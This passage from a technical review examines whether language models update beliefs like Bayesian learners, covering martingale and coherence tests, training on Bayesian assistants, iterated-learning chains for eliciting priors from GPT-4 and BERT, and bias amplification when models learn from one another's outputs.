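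The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, but it would be safer to say that they falsified it for learners that treat the data as exchangeable. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a coin tends to alternate, and gives heads a 40% chance after a head and 60% after a tail. If it has just seen a head, it forecasts 40%, but its average forecast after one more imagined flip is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. It fails the test because these forecasts differ, yet it could be applying Bayes's rule correctly to a prior that contains only alternating coins. Some language models do favour alternation when they produce random-looking flips. The documents in Xie and colleagues' theory also have a meaningful order, so even their ideal predictor might not pass. The distinction matters a good deal for judging whether the updating itself is faulty,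 but hardly matters for analysing a clinical trial, where a prior in which patient order counts would be wrong anyway.

### How far do coin flips move a forecast?

A language model can pass the martingale test and still change its forecasts by the wrong amount. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* measured the size of these changes in small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model assigned to heads and tails, using 50 wordings of the request for a coin flip. With no previous flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads.

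Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on the models' forecasts. Models without instruction training gave heads roughly a 60–80% chance whatever figure the prompt stated, and instruction-trained versions did only slightly better. Example flips helped more. Seeing three flips clearly improved the forecasts, although even 100 did not make them match the bias fully. A Bayesian who trusted the prompt, by contrast, would learn far more from being told that a coin lands heads 20% of the time than from seeing three flips.

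To study individual updates, the researchers showed the models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a learner that keeps counts a for heads and b for tails, and predicts heads with probability a/(a + b). At each flip, it multiplies both counts by a discount γ and adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. When γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 2 2B Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

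The discount has a large effect, though the researchers call it slight. The sum of the two counts levels off at 1/(1 − γ), so the forecast rests on the equivalent of about 11 flips when γ is 0.91 and fewer than two when it is 0.31. A Bayesian who expected the coin to change would also discount old flips. The coin data therefore support the weakest claim, that the outputs resemble a posterior on this task, provided the learner is assumed to have a short memory. The researchers say they do not claim that language models are themselves Bayesian.

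Discounting also makes the order of flips matter, but a discounted learner still passes the martingale test. With γ at 0.5 and both counts starting at 1, a head followed by a tail gives a forecast of 37.5% heads, while a tail followed by a head gives 62.5%. An ordinary Bayesian would forecast 50% both times. Yet for any γ, the discounted learner's forecast equals its average forecast after one imagined flip. Researchers therefore also have to shuffle a language model's examples to find out whether it ignores order.

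### Do the probabilities agree with one another?

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Someone who gives one outcome a 60% chance and its only alternative a 50% chance should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Philosophers call this guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and it is possible only when the probabilities break the rules of probability theory.

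Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations of the two, then put the answers into sums that must equal zero. One of these is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

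The results had a pattern psychologists had already found in people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero. Sums with one extra added term were too high, and those with two extra were about twice as far off. The larger models were more coherent than the smaller ones, but none was fully so.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement in which a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit the event, and combines the count with a prior centred on 50%. If θ is the underlying probability, the average judgement is

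(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. With N at 8 and β at 1, underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 become judgements of 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66. The sum above, which should be zero, is then 0.10. The incoherence comes from applying the same prior separately to every question, including questions whose answers constrain each other.

On this account, a learner uses Bayes's rule to make each judgement, but the judgements are still incoherent with one another. A rival account, in which random noise corrupts the count, predicts the same pattern of errors. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between the two accounts. They prefer the Bayesian one partly because of theories like that of Xie and colleagues, so their study isn't independent support for those theories.

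Newer models vary widely in how coherent their probabilities are. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. For example, if a train has an 80% chance of being late in snow and 10% otherwise, and the chance of snow is 30%, then the overall chance of a late train must be 31%. The researchers reworded each question to separate unstable answers from persistent incoherence. Two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three were persistently incoherent, by amounts that varied from item to item. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. Some language models can now fairly be called coherent on some kinds of question, but nobody can assume that a model is coherent without testing it.

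### Belief updating in newer models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report the most favourable results in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They compared models with different release dates, with and without reasoning before answering, and with and without the ability to run code. One of their test environments, ProteinWorld, generates new protein classes and laboratory experiments each time, so models can't have learned the answers in training. They give the model a prior, ask it to state its beliefs as results arrive, and compare those beliefs with a calculated posterior.

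Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes's rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly in problems with an exact formula, and remained consistent over more than ten data points. With code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no such formula. Any general claim that language models can't do Bayesian inference is therefore out of date. But writing out Bayes's rule, or running a program to apply it, is explicit calculation. Success at this is not evidence for the theory of Xie and colleagues, which concerns inference that next-token prediction carries out implicitly.

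Updating looks less reliable in conversation and games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) correlated the changes in language models' beliefs with the changes that Bayes's rule predicted. The models were approximately Bayesian, but they matched the rule less closely as interactions grew longer. A learner that moved every belief by half the right amount would still have a correlation of 1, so the paper also reported the slope of the relationship, which would reveal updates of the wrong size.

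In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian posteriors, and deviations remained even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes's rule. Large models could also follow a non-Bayesian rule when given its equation. The prompt evidently affects how a language model updates its beliefs, as well as what it updates on, so it is hard to attribute one fixed updating rule to the network.

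Agreement with Bayes's rule can also be too easy to be informative. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments in which participants state a prior, the likelihoods and a posterior. In one replication, GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, though the differences were statistically significant. In another, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the posterior 100% whatever the prior, so a correct answer there would show almost nothing about how a language model combines priors and likelihoods.

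### Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian

Training can help a language model that doesn't update well. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. It wasn't told the user's tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time, which had 624 possible combinations. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

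An exact Bayesian program, which started with all 624 combinations equally likely, was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Most of the language models hardly improved over those rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the best, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Human participants went from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* attributes such results to rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

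Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further on recorded conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong early on. The figures show accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
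|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Training on the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, worked better than training on correct answers. A likely reason is that an early correct answer depends on knowledge the assistant couldn't have had, while the program's guess follows from the evidence in the conversation. After this training, the models agreed with the program on about 80% of choices. Gemma also became more sensitive to how much a user's choice revealed, for example when two flights differed in only one respect.

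The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. Training raised Gemma's final accuracy from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations, and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian solution is hard to write down. With 500 human users, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because many people share preferences such as low prices, but only the trained models improved over the rounds.

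This transfer is some evidence for consistent updating across tasks, and stronger than a good fit on flights alone. But the tasks cover a narrow range, since all of them involved inferring a user's preferences from choices. The training also did more than reveal an ability that better prompting could have brought out, since step-by-step prompting and 30 rounds instead of five had both helped little. Qiu and colleagues did not try the training on reasoning models, and left open whether those would benefit.

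### Does the network compute a posterior?

None of these experiments establishes the strongest claim, because a good Bayesian fit does not show how the network produced its predictions. For example, a network could give the exact Bayesian forecast for any sequence of coin flips, assuming a uniform prior, by counting heads and tails, adding one to each count, and dividing the new heads count by the new total. It would not need to represent a probability for each possible bias of the coin.

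The same holds for harder problems. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that a network can make near-optimal Bayesian predictions while running a quite different algorithm, such as fitting a line by small successive corrections. Training rewards good predictions on average over the tasks in the data, whichever algorithm produces them. Qiu and colleagues trained their models only to reproduce the words of a Bayesian assistant, and they leave for future work the question of whether anything in the networks' activations represents a probability distribution over users' preferences.

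## Can chains of answers reveal a model's prior beliefs?

A Bayesian account of a language model's answers needs a prior, and researchers can't observe that prior directly. Asking the model for it is unreliable, because stated probabilities are often incoherent and chatbots decline some questions. Inferring it from behaviour is also difficult because, as Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) point out in *PriorProbe*, different combinations of prior and likelihood can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists can instead link many answers into a chain, using each answer to create the next question. Under certain conditions, the answers late in the chain are random draws from the learner's prior.

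### From language change to a sampling method

These chains began as a model of how languages change. In iterated learning, each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced, as in the game of Telephone, where players pass a whispered message along a line. In 2001 the linguist Simon Kirby used computer simulations of this process to study how universal features of language might arise, such as compositionality, in which parts of an utterance correspond to parts of what it describes. The first simulated learner receives some utterances, guesses the language behind them, and uses that guess to produce utterances for the next learner.

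*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports that compositional languages emerged in simulations with very different learners. In all of them, each learner received only a limited sample of the language, a constraint called a "bottleneck". A sceptic could reply that the learning programs were biased towards compositional languages from the start, and that the chain only made this bias visible.

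Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed when the sceptic would be right. They assumed all learners share a prior P(h) and a likelihood P(d | h). Each learner is a sampler, meaning that it sees data d and draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior P(h | d). It then produces new data using P(d | h).

Now imagine many such chains running side by side, and suppose that the current learners hold each hypothesis in proportion to its prior. Across the chains, their data then have the overall probability P(d), which is the sum of P(d | h) P(h) over all hypotheses. The probability that the next learner adopts a particular hypothesis h is

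Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes's rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. Once the hypotheses match the prior, they therefore continue to match it.

The chains also have to reach the prior, which they do from any starting point if learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and do not cycle through them at fixed intervals. The distance from the prior then shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the starting data enter the chain once, whereas the prior affects every learner's inference. A chain can still get stuck if, for example, two languages have no utterances in common and speakers never make mistakes, because no learner will ever have a reason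 to switch.

Statisticians already used this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to sample from complicated distributions. A Gibbs sampler draws one variable while holding the others fixed, then draws the next, and so on. In iterated learning, the two variables are the hypothesis and the data. The result also holds for learners that average over hypotheses instead of sampling one, because both kinds of learner produce data with the same probabilities.

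Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior then reflects everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and experience in other areas. So an elicited prior need not be a belief that the learner could state or has stored anywhere.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) tested the theory on people who learned mathematical functions from one another's responses. The chains settled as the theory predicted, which gave psychologists a way to measure people's priors. They have since used this method to study priors about categories, causal relationships and everyday quantities.

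### Samplers and maximisers

The result depends on learners drawing hypotheses at random. A maximiser, which always picks the most probable hypothesis, produces a different kind of chain.

Suppose hypothesis A produces the datum a with probability 0.8 and b otherwise, while hypothesis B produces b with probability 0.8 and a otherwise. Suppose also that a learner's prior for A is 0.7. After seeing a, the learner's posterior for A is 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. After seeing b, it is 0.14/0.38, or 0.368.

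If the current learner holds A, the next sampler adopts A with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368, or 0.796. If the current learner holds B, the probability is 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or 0.475. The chain settles when switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A. This happens when the probability of A is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.204), or 0.7, which is the prior. Starting from B, the probability of A rises quickly, to 0.475 after one learner, 0.63 after two and 0.68 after three.

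A maximiser with the same prior picks A whenever it sees a, and B whenever it sees b. The next learner therefore has a 0.8 probability of keeping the current hypothesis, whether A or B, and the chain spends half its time on each. Any prior between 0.2 and 0.8 gives this result. With a prior of 0.85 on A, the posterior for A is 0.59 even after b, so every maximiser picks A.

| Prior for A | Samplers settle at | Maximisers settle at |
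|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1 |

A chain of maximisers can thus hide a clear preference or turn it into a certainty. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* adds that the strength of a learning bias may be unrelated to how strongly the world's languages reflect it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a chain to measure a learner's prior beliefs.

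At temperature 0, a language model picks the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it samples from its predicted probabilities, but it may still assign almost all the probability to a single answer.

### Eliciting GPT-4's priors

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, unlike in chains where each model trains on the previous model's output. The work fits the definition of cognitive interpretability, though they do not call it that, because they analyse GPT-4's answers with a theory first developed for human learners.

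One task concerned how long men live. The prompt gave a man's current age and asked what age he might reach. If GPT-4 answered 80, a program picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and put it in the next prompt. A learner in the theory both infers hypotheses and produces data, but here GPT-4 only inferred the hypotheses, and the program produced the data from a likelihood chosen by the researchers. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at temperature 1.

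The most informative task was about causes. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene after exposure to a protein, and how many of another 16 did without exposure. It then estimated the corresponding numbers for new samples of 100 fragments. These estimates gave two strengths between 0 and 1, w₀ for background causes and w₁ for the protein. If the protein switches the gene on, the probability that an exposed fragment has an active gene is

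1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

If the protein switches the gene off, the probability is w₀(1 − w₁). With w₀ at 0.3 and w₁ at 0.5, these probabilities are 0.65 and 0.15. The program used the formulas to simulate the results in the next prompt. The chains settled after seven or eight steps.

Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether the elicited priors could predict new answers. They collected more causal judgements from GPT-4, using samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and compared them with the predictions of three Bayesian models that differed only in their priors. One model used the elicited priors. Another used a uniform prior, which makes all strengths equally likely. The third used the "sparse and strong" prior, which came from research on people and favours a few strong causes over many weak ones. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between each model's predictions and GPT-4's judgements,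 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prior | Error, generative causes | Correlation, generative causes | Error, preventive causes | Correlation, preventive causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Elicited from GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior, but their results support only the weaker claim that the elicited priors contained some information about GPT-4's later judgements. The elicited priors gave an error only 0.02 lower than the uniform prior did on generative causes, and a slightly higher error on preventive ones. All three models had errors of about 0.2 or more, which is large for this scale.

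The sparse and strong prior was also at a disadvantage. One parameter sets how strongly it favours sparse, strong causes, and the researchers fixed this at a value estimated from people. Setting the parameter to zero gives the uniform prior, so a version fitted to GPT-4's judgements would have matched them at least as well as the uniform prior did.

GPT-4's causal priors looked similar to human ones, including in four other versions of the task with different cover stories. But Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs. They made the same kind of comparison for six everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film earnings, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs, film running times and cake baking times. The most common values matched, but the distributions sometimes had different shapes. For example, people overestimate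 how long pharaohs reigned, but GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

Zhu and Griffiths also wanted priors for events that GPT-4 would usually decline to predict. They chose events with two stages, such as human-level AI followed by superhuman AI. They gave GPT-4 a year for the earlier stage and asked when the later one would happen. For the next prompt, the program picked another year for the earlier stage at random, between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median answers at the end of the chains were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. For comparison, they cite a 2023 survey in which experts gave superhuman AI a 50% chance by 2047.

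### When the likelihoods differ

The convergence proof requires the program to produce data the way the learner assumes. If it doesn't, the chain can still settle, but not necessarily on the prior. Yan and colleagues raise this concern about experiments with people, and it applies equally to language models. Suppose a sampler in the two-hypothesis example believes a hypothesis produces its typical datum 80% of the time, but the program produces it 95% of the time. If the sampler's prior for A is 0.7, the chain settles at a probability of 0.76 for A.

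The error can be much larger. In the superhuman AI task, the program treated every year from 2024 up to GPT-4's answer as equally likely for human-level AI. Suppose that a language model instead assumes that superhuman AI always arrives exactly ten years after human-level AI. Given 2035 for human-level AI, it will answer 2045 whatever its prior, provided that the prior does not exclude that year. If the chain settles at an average answer of m, the average year in the next prompt is halfway between 2024 and m, and the next answer is ten years later:

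m = (2024 + m)/2 + 10

The solution is 2044, and the median answer is about 2043. With an assumed gap of five years, the average would be 2034. The chain always settles in the same place, but that place depends on the assumed gap and the program's earliest year, and hardly at all on the prior.

GPT-4 may not have followed any rule like this, but its median of 2042 is compatible with one. The researchers could check by comparing each answer with the year in its prompt. If GPT-4 added a fixed gap to the given year, its answers would move by as much as that year did. Under the likelihood that the program used, the answers should barely change as long as the given year is well before the dates to which GPT-4's prior gives most weight. The causal task has some protection against a mismatch, because a badly distorted prior would probably have predicted the new judgements poorly, but the forecasts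 had no such test.

Yan and colleagues avoid choosing a likelihood by having each participant supply it. Their method for people, PriorProbe, extends an earlier technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, which samples the examples that belong to a person's category. In their version of this step, a participant sees an emotion word and two faces, and chooses the face that better shows the emotion. The chosen face stays for the next comparison, against a new alternative. The theory assumes that the participant chooses a new face f′ over the current face f with probability

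P(f′ | e) / [P(f | e) + P(f′ | e)]

where e is the emotion. If a broad smile is three times as probable as a slight one in someone's category of happy faces, they should choose it 75% of the time. Over many comparisons, the chain then spends three times as long on the broad smile. A participant who always chose the better example would instead drive the chain towards a single ideal face, so the technique also requires random choices.

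PriorProbe alternates these trials with ones in which the participant sees a face and chooses between two emotions. Together, the two kinds of trial provide samples of the likelihood and the prior. Adding each person's prior to a neural network improved its predictions of how that person would classify ambiguous expressions. Zhu, Griffiths and Yan had already used Markov chain methods to study language models' representations in 2024. In principle, PriorProbe's two-part procedure could show whether a language model's likelihood matches the one an experimenter assumes.

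### False priors

GPT-4's results on coins were stranger, with most of its estimates close to either 0 or 100% heads by the last step. Each prompt gave the outcome of ten flips and asked how many heads to expect in 100 more. The program then simulated ten flips of a coin that lands heads as often as GPT-4 had predicted, and put the outcome in the next prompt. Zhu and Griffiths interpret the extreme estimates as a U-shaped prior and compare them with a similar pattern in people, although the human chains they cite were about how often each of two words was used to label an object.

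In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) offer an explanation that requires no prior. Suppose a language model copies the proportion it sees, so that 3 heads in 10 flips lead it to predict 30 in 100. The program then flips a coin with a 30% chance of heads ten times and might get 2 or 4 heads, and the model copies that new proportion. The estimates wander until the program happens to produce ten heads or ten tails, and from then on the model always predicts only heads or only tails.

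Copying therefore produces a U-shaped distribution even when the model has no prior belief in extreme coins. Cui and Yu call such a result a "false prior". They also show that the share of chains ending in all heads must equal the starting proportion of heads, because the expected number of heads is the same at every step. A chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 has a 30% chance of ending in all heads.

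Zhu and Griffiths's own results have features that fit this account. They started their coin chains from biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If they used these about equally often, copying would produce a roughly symmetrical U when they pooled the chains. Twelve steps would be enough to make the U obvious, because the variance of estimates starting from a fair coin would reach about 72% of its value in a complete split between 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as settled after one step, but they also describe the distribution as shifting gradually. Copying would spread the estimates without changing their average, and a test sensitive mainly to higher or lower values could easily fail to detect that.

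As a remedy, Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different values and comparing where they end. A sampler's chains converge to the same prior from any reasonable starting point, whereas where a copier's chains end depends on where they started. They tried this on six language models from 2024, at temperature 1.

| Model | Did the start affect where coin chains ended? | Where they ended |
|---|---|---|
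| GPT-4o mini | Yes | All heads or all tails, at close to the rates copying predicts |
| GPT-4o | No | Almost always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Mostly all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | No | Around half heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | Mostly low proportions of heads |

GPT-4o mini's chains evidently did not reveal a prior. GPT-4o's result did not depend on the starting value, but it is also misleading. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave the all-tails end but not the all-heads end. A small reluctance to give one answer made the model appear nearly certain about coins, which is why Cui and Yu don't interpret the result as a belief that coins always land heads.

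In the lifespan task, all six models ended with similar distributions from every start. Cui and Yu infer that the models were sampling, but the test can't show that. The maximisers in the two-hypothesis example and the model that always adds ten years also end in the same place from any start, and the maximisers settle at 0.5 when their prior is 0.7. Cui and Yu acknowledge that some deterministic processes pass their test, though they argue that passing typically indicates a specific prior. Even where it does, the chain may give that prior the wrong strength.

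The test is therefore more useful for rejecting a supposed prior than for confirming one. A more direct check on randomness would be to send the same prompt many times and see how much the answers vary. If they hardly vary, either the model is not sampling from its posterior on that question or the posterior is very narrow. The six models did not include the original GPT-4, so its U-shaped coin prior remains doubtful but not disproved.

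### Reproducing sentences with BERT

An earlier study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, used chains with random sampling built into the procedure. BERT learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. It does not normally write a sentence from left to right, so researchers can't find out which sentences it assigns high probability by generating text in the usual way. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) hid one token of a sentence at a time, replaced it with a random draw from BERT's probabilities, and repeated this thousands of times.

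This resembles ordinary Gibbs sampling, except that BERT's predictions for different positions may be inconsistent. Its probability for a first word given the second, and for the second given the first, may not come from any single distribution over word pairs. If the program visits the positions in a fixed order, the chain still converges, but the distribution it converges to can depend on the order. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore chose each position at random. A theorem shows that this gives a single distribution over sentences, which approaches that of the training text as BERT's predictions improve.

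The chains could also get stuck on phrases such as "Papua New Guinea", where any two words make the third almost certain. To prevent this, the researchers gave each round a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding the whole sentence and starting again. They discarded the first 1,000 rounds and kept only every 500th sentence after that, so that the samples would be nearly independent.

Unlike GPT-4's priors, BERT's could be checked against known training data, which came from Wikipedia and a collection of books. In 5,000 sampled sentences of 11 tokens each, the frequency ranks of words correlated at 0.75 with their ranks in the training text, compared with 0.48 for a rival sampling method. BERT's sentences contained slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions, and their grammar was a little simpler.

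Yamakoshi and colleagues also recruited 1,016 people to rate the naturalness of sentences from 0 to 100. Short sentences from BERT's chains scored about 10 points below those from Wikipedia, and longer ones scored lower still. Some of BERT's sentences were grammatical but absurd, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Grammatical features, sentence length and the probability BERT gave each sentence did not fully explain the lower ratings, so the chains revealed faults those measures missed.

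These results are easier to interpret than GPT-4's because the researchers sampled directly from BERT's probabilities and did not have to guess what likelihood it used. They are also narrower, since they show which sentences of one fixed length have high probability under BERT, not its beliefs about coins or causes. Researchers can sample sentences without a chain from models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2.

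### Inferring priors without a chain

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimate priors directly from the probabilities that open models give to a fixed set of answers. They use Bayes's rule to summarise the models' behaviour and do not claim that the networks apply it. For each prompt, they divide an answer's probability by that of a reference answer and take the logarithm. They treat the result, y, as the sum of a prior preference u, the evidence in the prompt, and noise.

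Their experiments used prompts that contained no evidence for any answer. In that case, the best estimate of u from m prompts is

u = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ) / (m + τσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ controls how strongly the method pulls the estimate towards zero. With many prompts, τσ² hardly matters, and the inferred prior is close to the average answer to an uninformative question.

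In one experiment, models were shown random strings of letters and asked which shift cipher had produced them, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Two small Gemma 3 models favoured low shifts, and the larger of them put most of its probability on a single one. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma's preference might come from the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. But a general preference for certain numbers would produce the same pattern, and several language models favour 3 and 7 when asked for a random number.

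The method gave more useful results on questions about social groups that left out the information needed to answer them. The possible answers were one that fitted a stereotype, one that went against it, and "unknown", which was correct. Gemma 3 4B had similar overall bias scores for religion and disability, but the inferred priors showed different problems. For religion, the prior put most of its probability on "unknown", and the rest favoured the stereotype. For disability, it put little on "unknown" and substantial amounts on both of the other answers, so the model's main fault was guessing instead of answering "unknown".

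Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method on prompts that contain real evidence. For such prompts, they would have to specify how strongly each one supports each answer. An error in these values would distort the inferred prior, just as a mismatched likelihood can distort the result of a chain.

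## What happens when models learn from one another's outputs?

Zhu and Griffiths built chains of GPT-4's answers to measure its priors. Similar chains now arise outside experiments, because developers train new language models on text from older ones, and software agents built on language models pass messages to each other. Researchers can also use iterated learning to predict how such a chain changes the material passed along it.

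### Imitation, interaction and transmission

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues divide each generation of a chain into three phases. In the imitation phase, a new model starts from a prior that all the models share and updates it on examples from its predecessor. In the interaction phase, which Griffiths and Kalish's proof doesn't include, the model applies what it has learned to some task, and the results rule out hypotheses that don't work. In the transmission phase, the model takes the most probable remaining hypothesis and uses it to produce examples for the next model.

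Ren and colleagues predict that the chain converges on one hypothesis, normally the one with the highest prior among those the interaction phase allows, so even a slight initial preference can become absolute. If the preferred hypothesis is good, this makes the model's outputs more reliable. But if two hypotheses are good, the chain loses the less probable one and the outputs become less varied. Designers can steer the chain without changing the prior by changing which hypotheses the interaction phase allows.

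This is a stronger prediction than Griffiths and Kalish made for samplers, whose chains only converge to the prior. The prediction depends on the learners being maximisers. Ren and colleagues argue that language models behave like maximisers in this setting even though they sample their words. Their argument is reasonable if the prompt contains enough examples to put nearly all the posterior probability on one hypothesis, but less so if it contains only a few.

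Even maximisers do not always amplify a bias. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, each hypothesis produces its typical datum 80% of the time and the prior for A is 0.7. If each maximiser sees one datum, the chain spends half its time on A. If each sees two, a learner with mixed data chooses A because the prior favours it, so the chain switches from A to B with probability 0.04 and from B to A with probability 0.36. It then spends 90% of its time on A. With three data, the majority always outweighs the prior, and the chain again spends half its time on A.

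### Planted biases and filters

Ren and colleagues tested their predictions by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B a puzzle. A model saw several groups of objects, learned whether each group turned on a light, and labelled every object "on", "off" or "undetermined". Five objects can be labelled in 243 ways, and each way is a possible rule. The model then wrote new examples from its rule, a fresh copy inferred a rule from those examples, and the process repeated. The models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero over successive rounds, and fell faster at lower temperatures.

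The researchers could not measure the prior, because a model needed at least one example before it could propose a rule, so they introduced a bias instead. They renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment", which made "screen: off" a more probable phrase. They varied the strength of the bias across six versions of the prompt. Stronger biases dominated the chain sooner. When the examples gave only weak evidence, five of the six versions ended with near-certainty that the screen was off, while stronger evidence reduced the bias's effect. These results support the Bayesian account over simple drift, because the chains responded to changes in both the prior and the evidence.

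To test the filter, they chose eight starting examples that fitted two rules differing only in the screen's status. The target rule had the screen off. In some chains the model checked its own rule against the starting examples, and in others a program did. The table shows how often the final rule had the screen off and fitted all eight examples.

| Model | No filter | Model checks itself | Program checks |
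|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (older version) | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 (newer version) | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | not tested | 30% |

Without a filter, mistakes built up, and the final rules explained only five or six of the eight examples on average. The program helped every model, but self-checking made Claude 3 Haiku worse. Mixtral was an exception to the predicted amplification. Its final rule had the screen off in only 20–30% of chains, no more often than if it had picked one of the three labels at random.

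Ren and colleagues asked models to invent acronyms and found a bias towards common words that nobody had planted. Each generation wrote 20 new acronyms after reading the previous generation's. Chains that started with 20% to 50% common words ended with more than 90%. This is the same preference for probable text that McCoy and colleagues found in decoding tasks. When a filter passed on only uncommon acronyms, the final share of common words was between 22% and 50%. The filter mostly slowed the drift, although Ren and colleagues describe the final share as lower than at the start. By their own figures, it was lower in only one of five conditions.

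A filter works best when it adds information the chain lacks. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved nearly as well as single players with unlimited lives, because every player learned something new from both the game and the message.

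### The telephone game

Researchers can't usually list every hypothesis that might lie behind a piece of prose. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by measuring the text's toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty, without assuming anything about priors. A language model received a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Another copy of the model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran five of these chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions.

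They looked for attractors, which are values that a chain approaches from many different starting points. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × starting value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads towards an attractor at I / (1 − s), with a strength of 1 − s. Suppose I is 600 characters and s is 0.4. The attractor is then at 1,000 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at 2,000 characters would be 1,400 characters long at the end of the chain, and 1,160 after another 50 steps.

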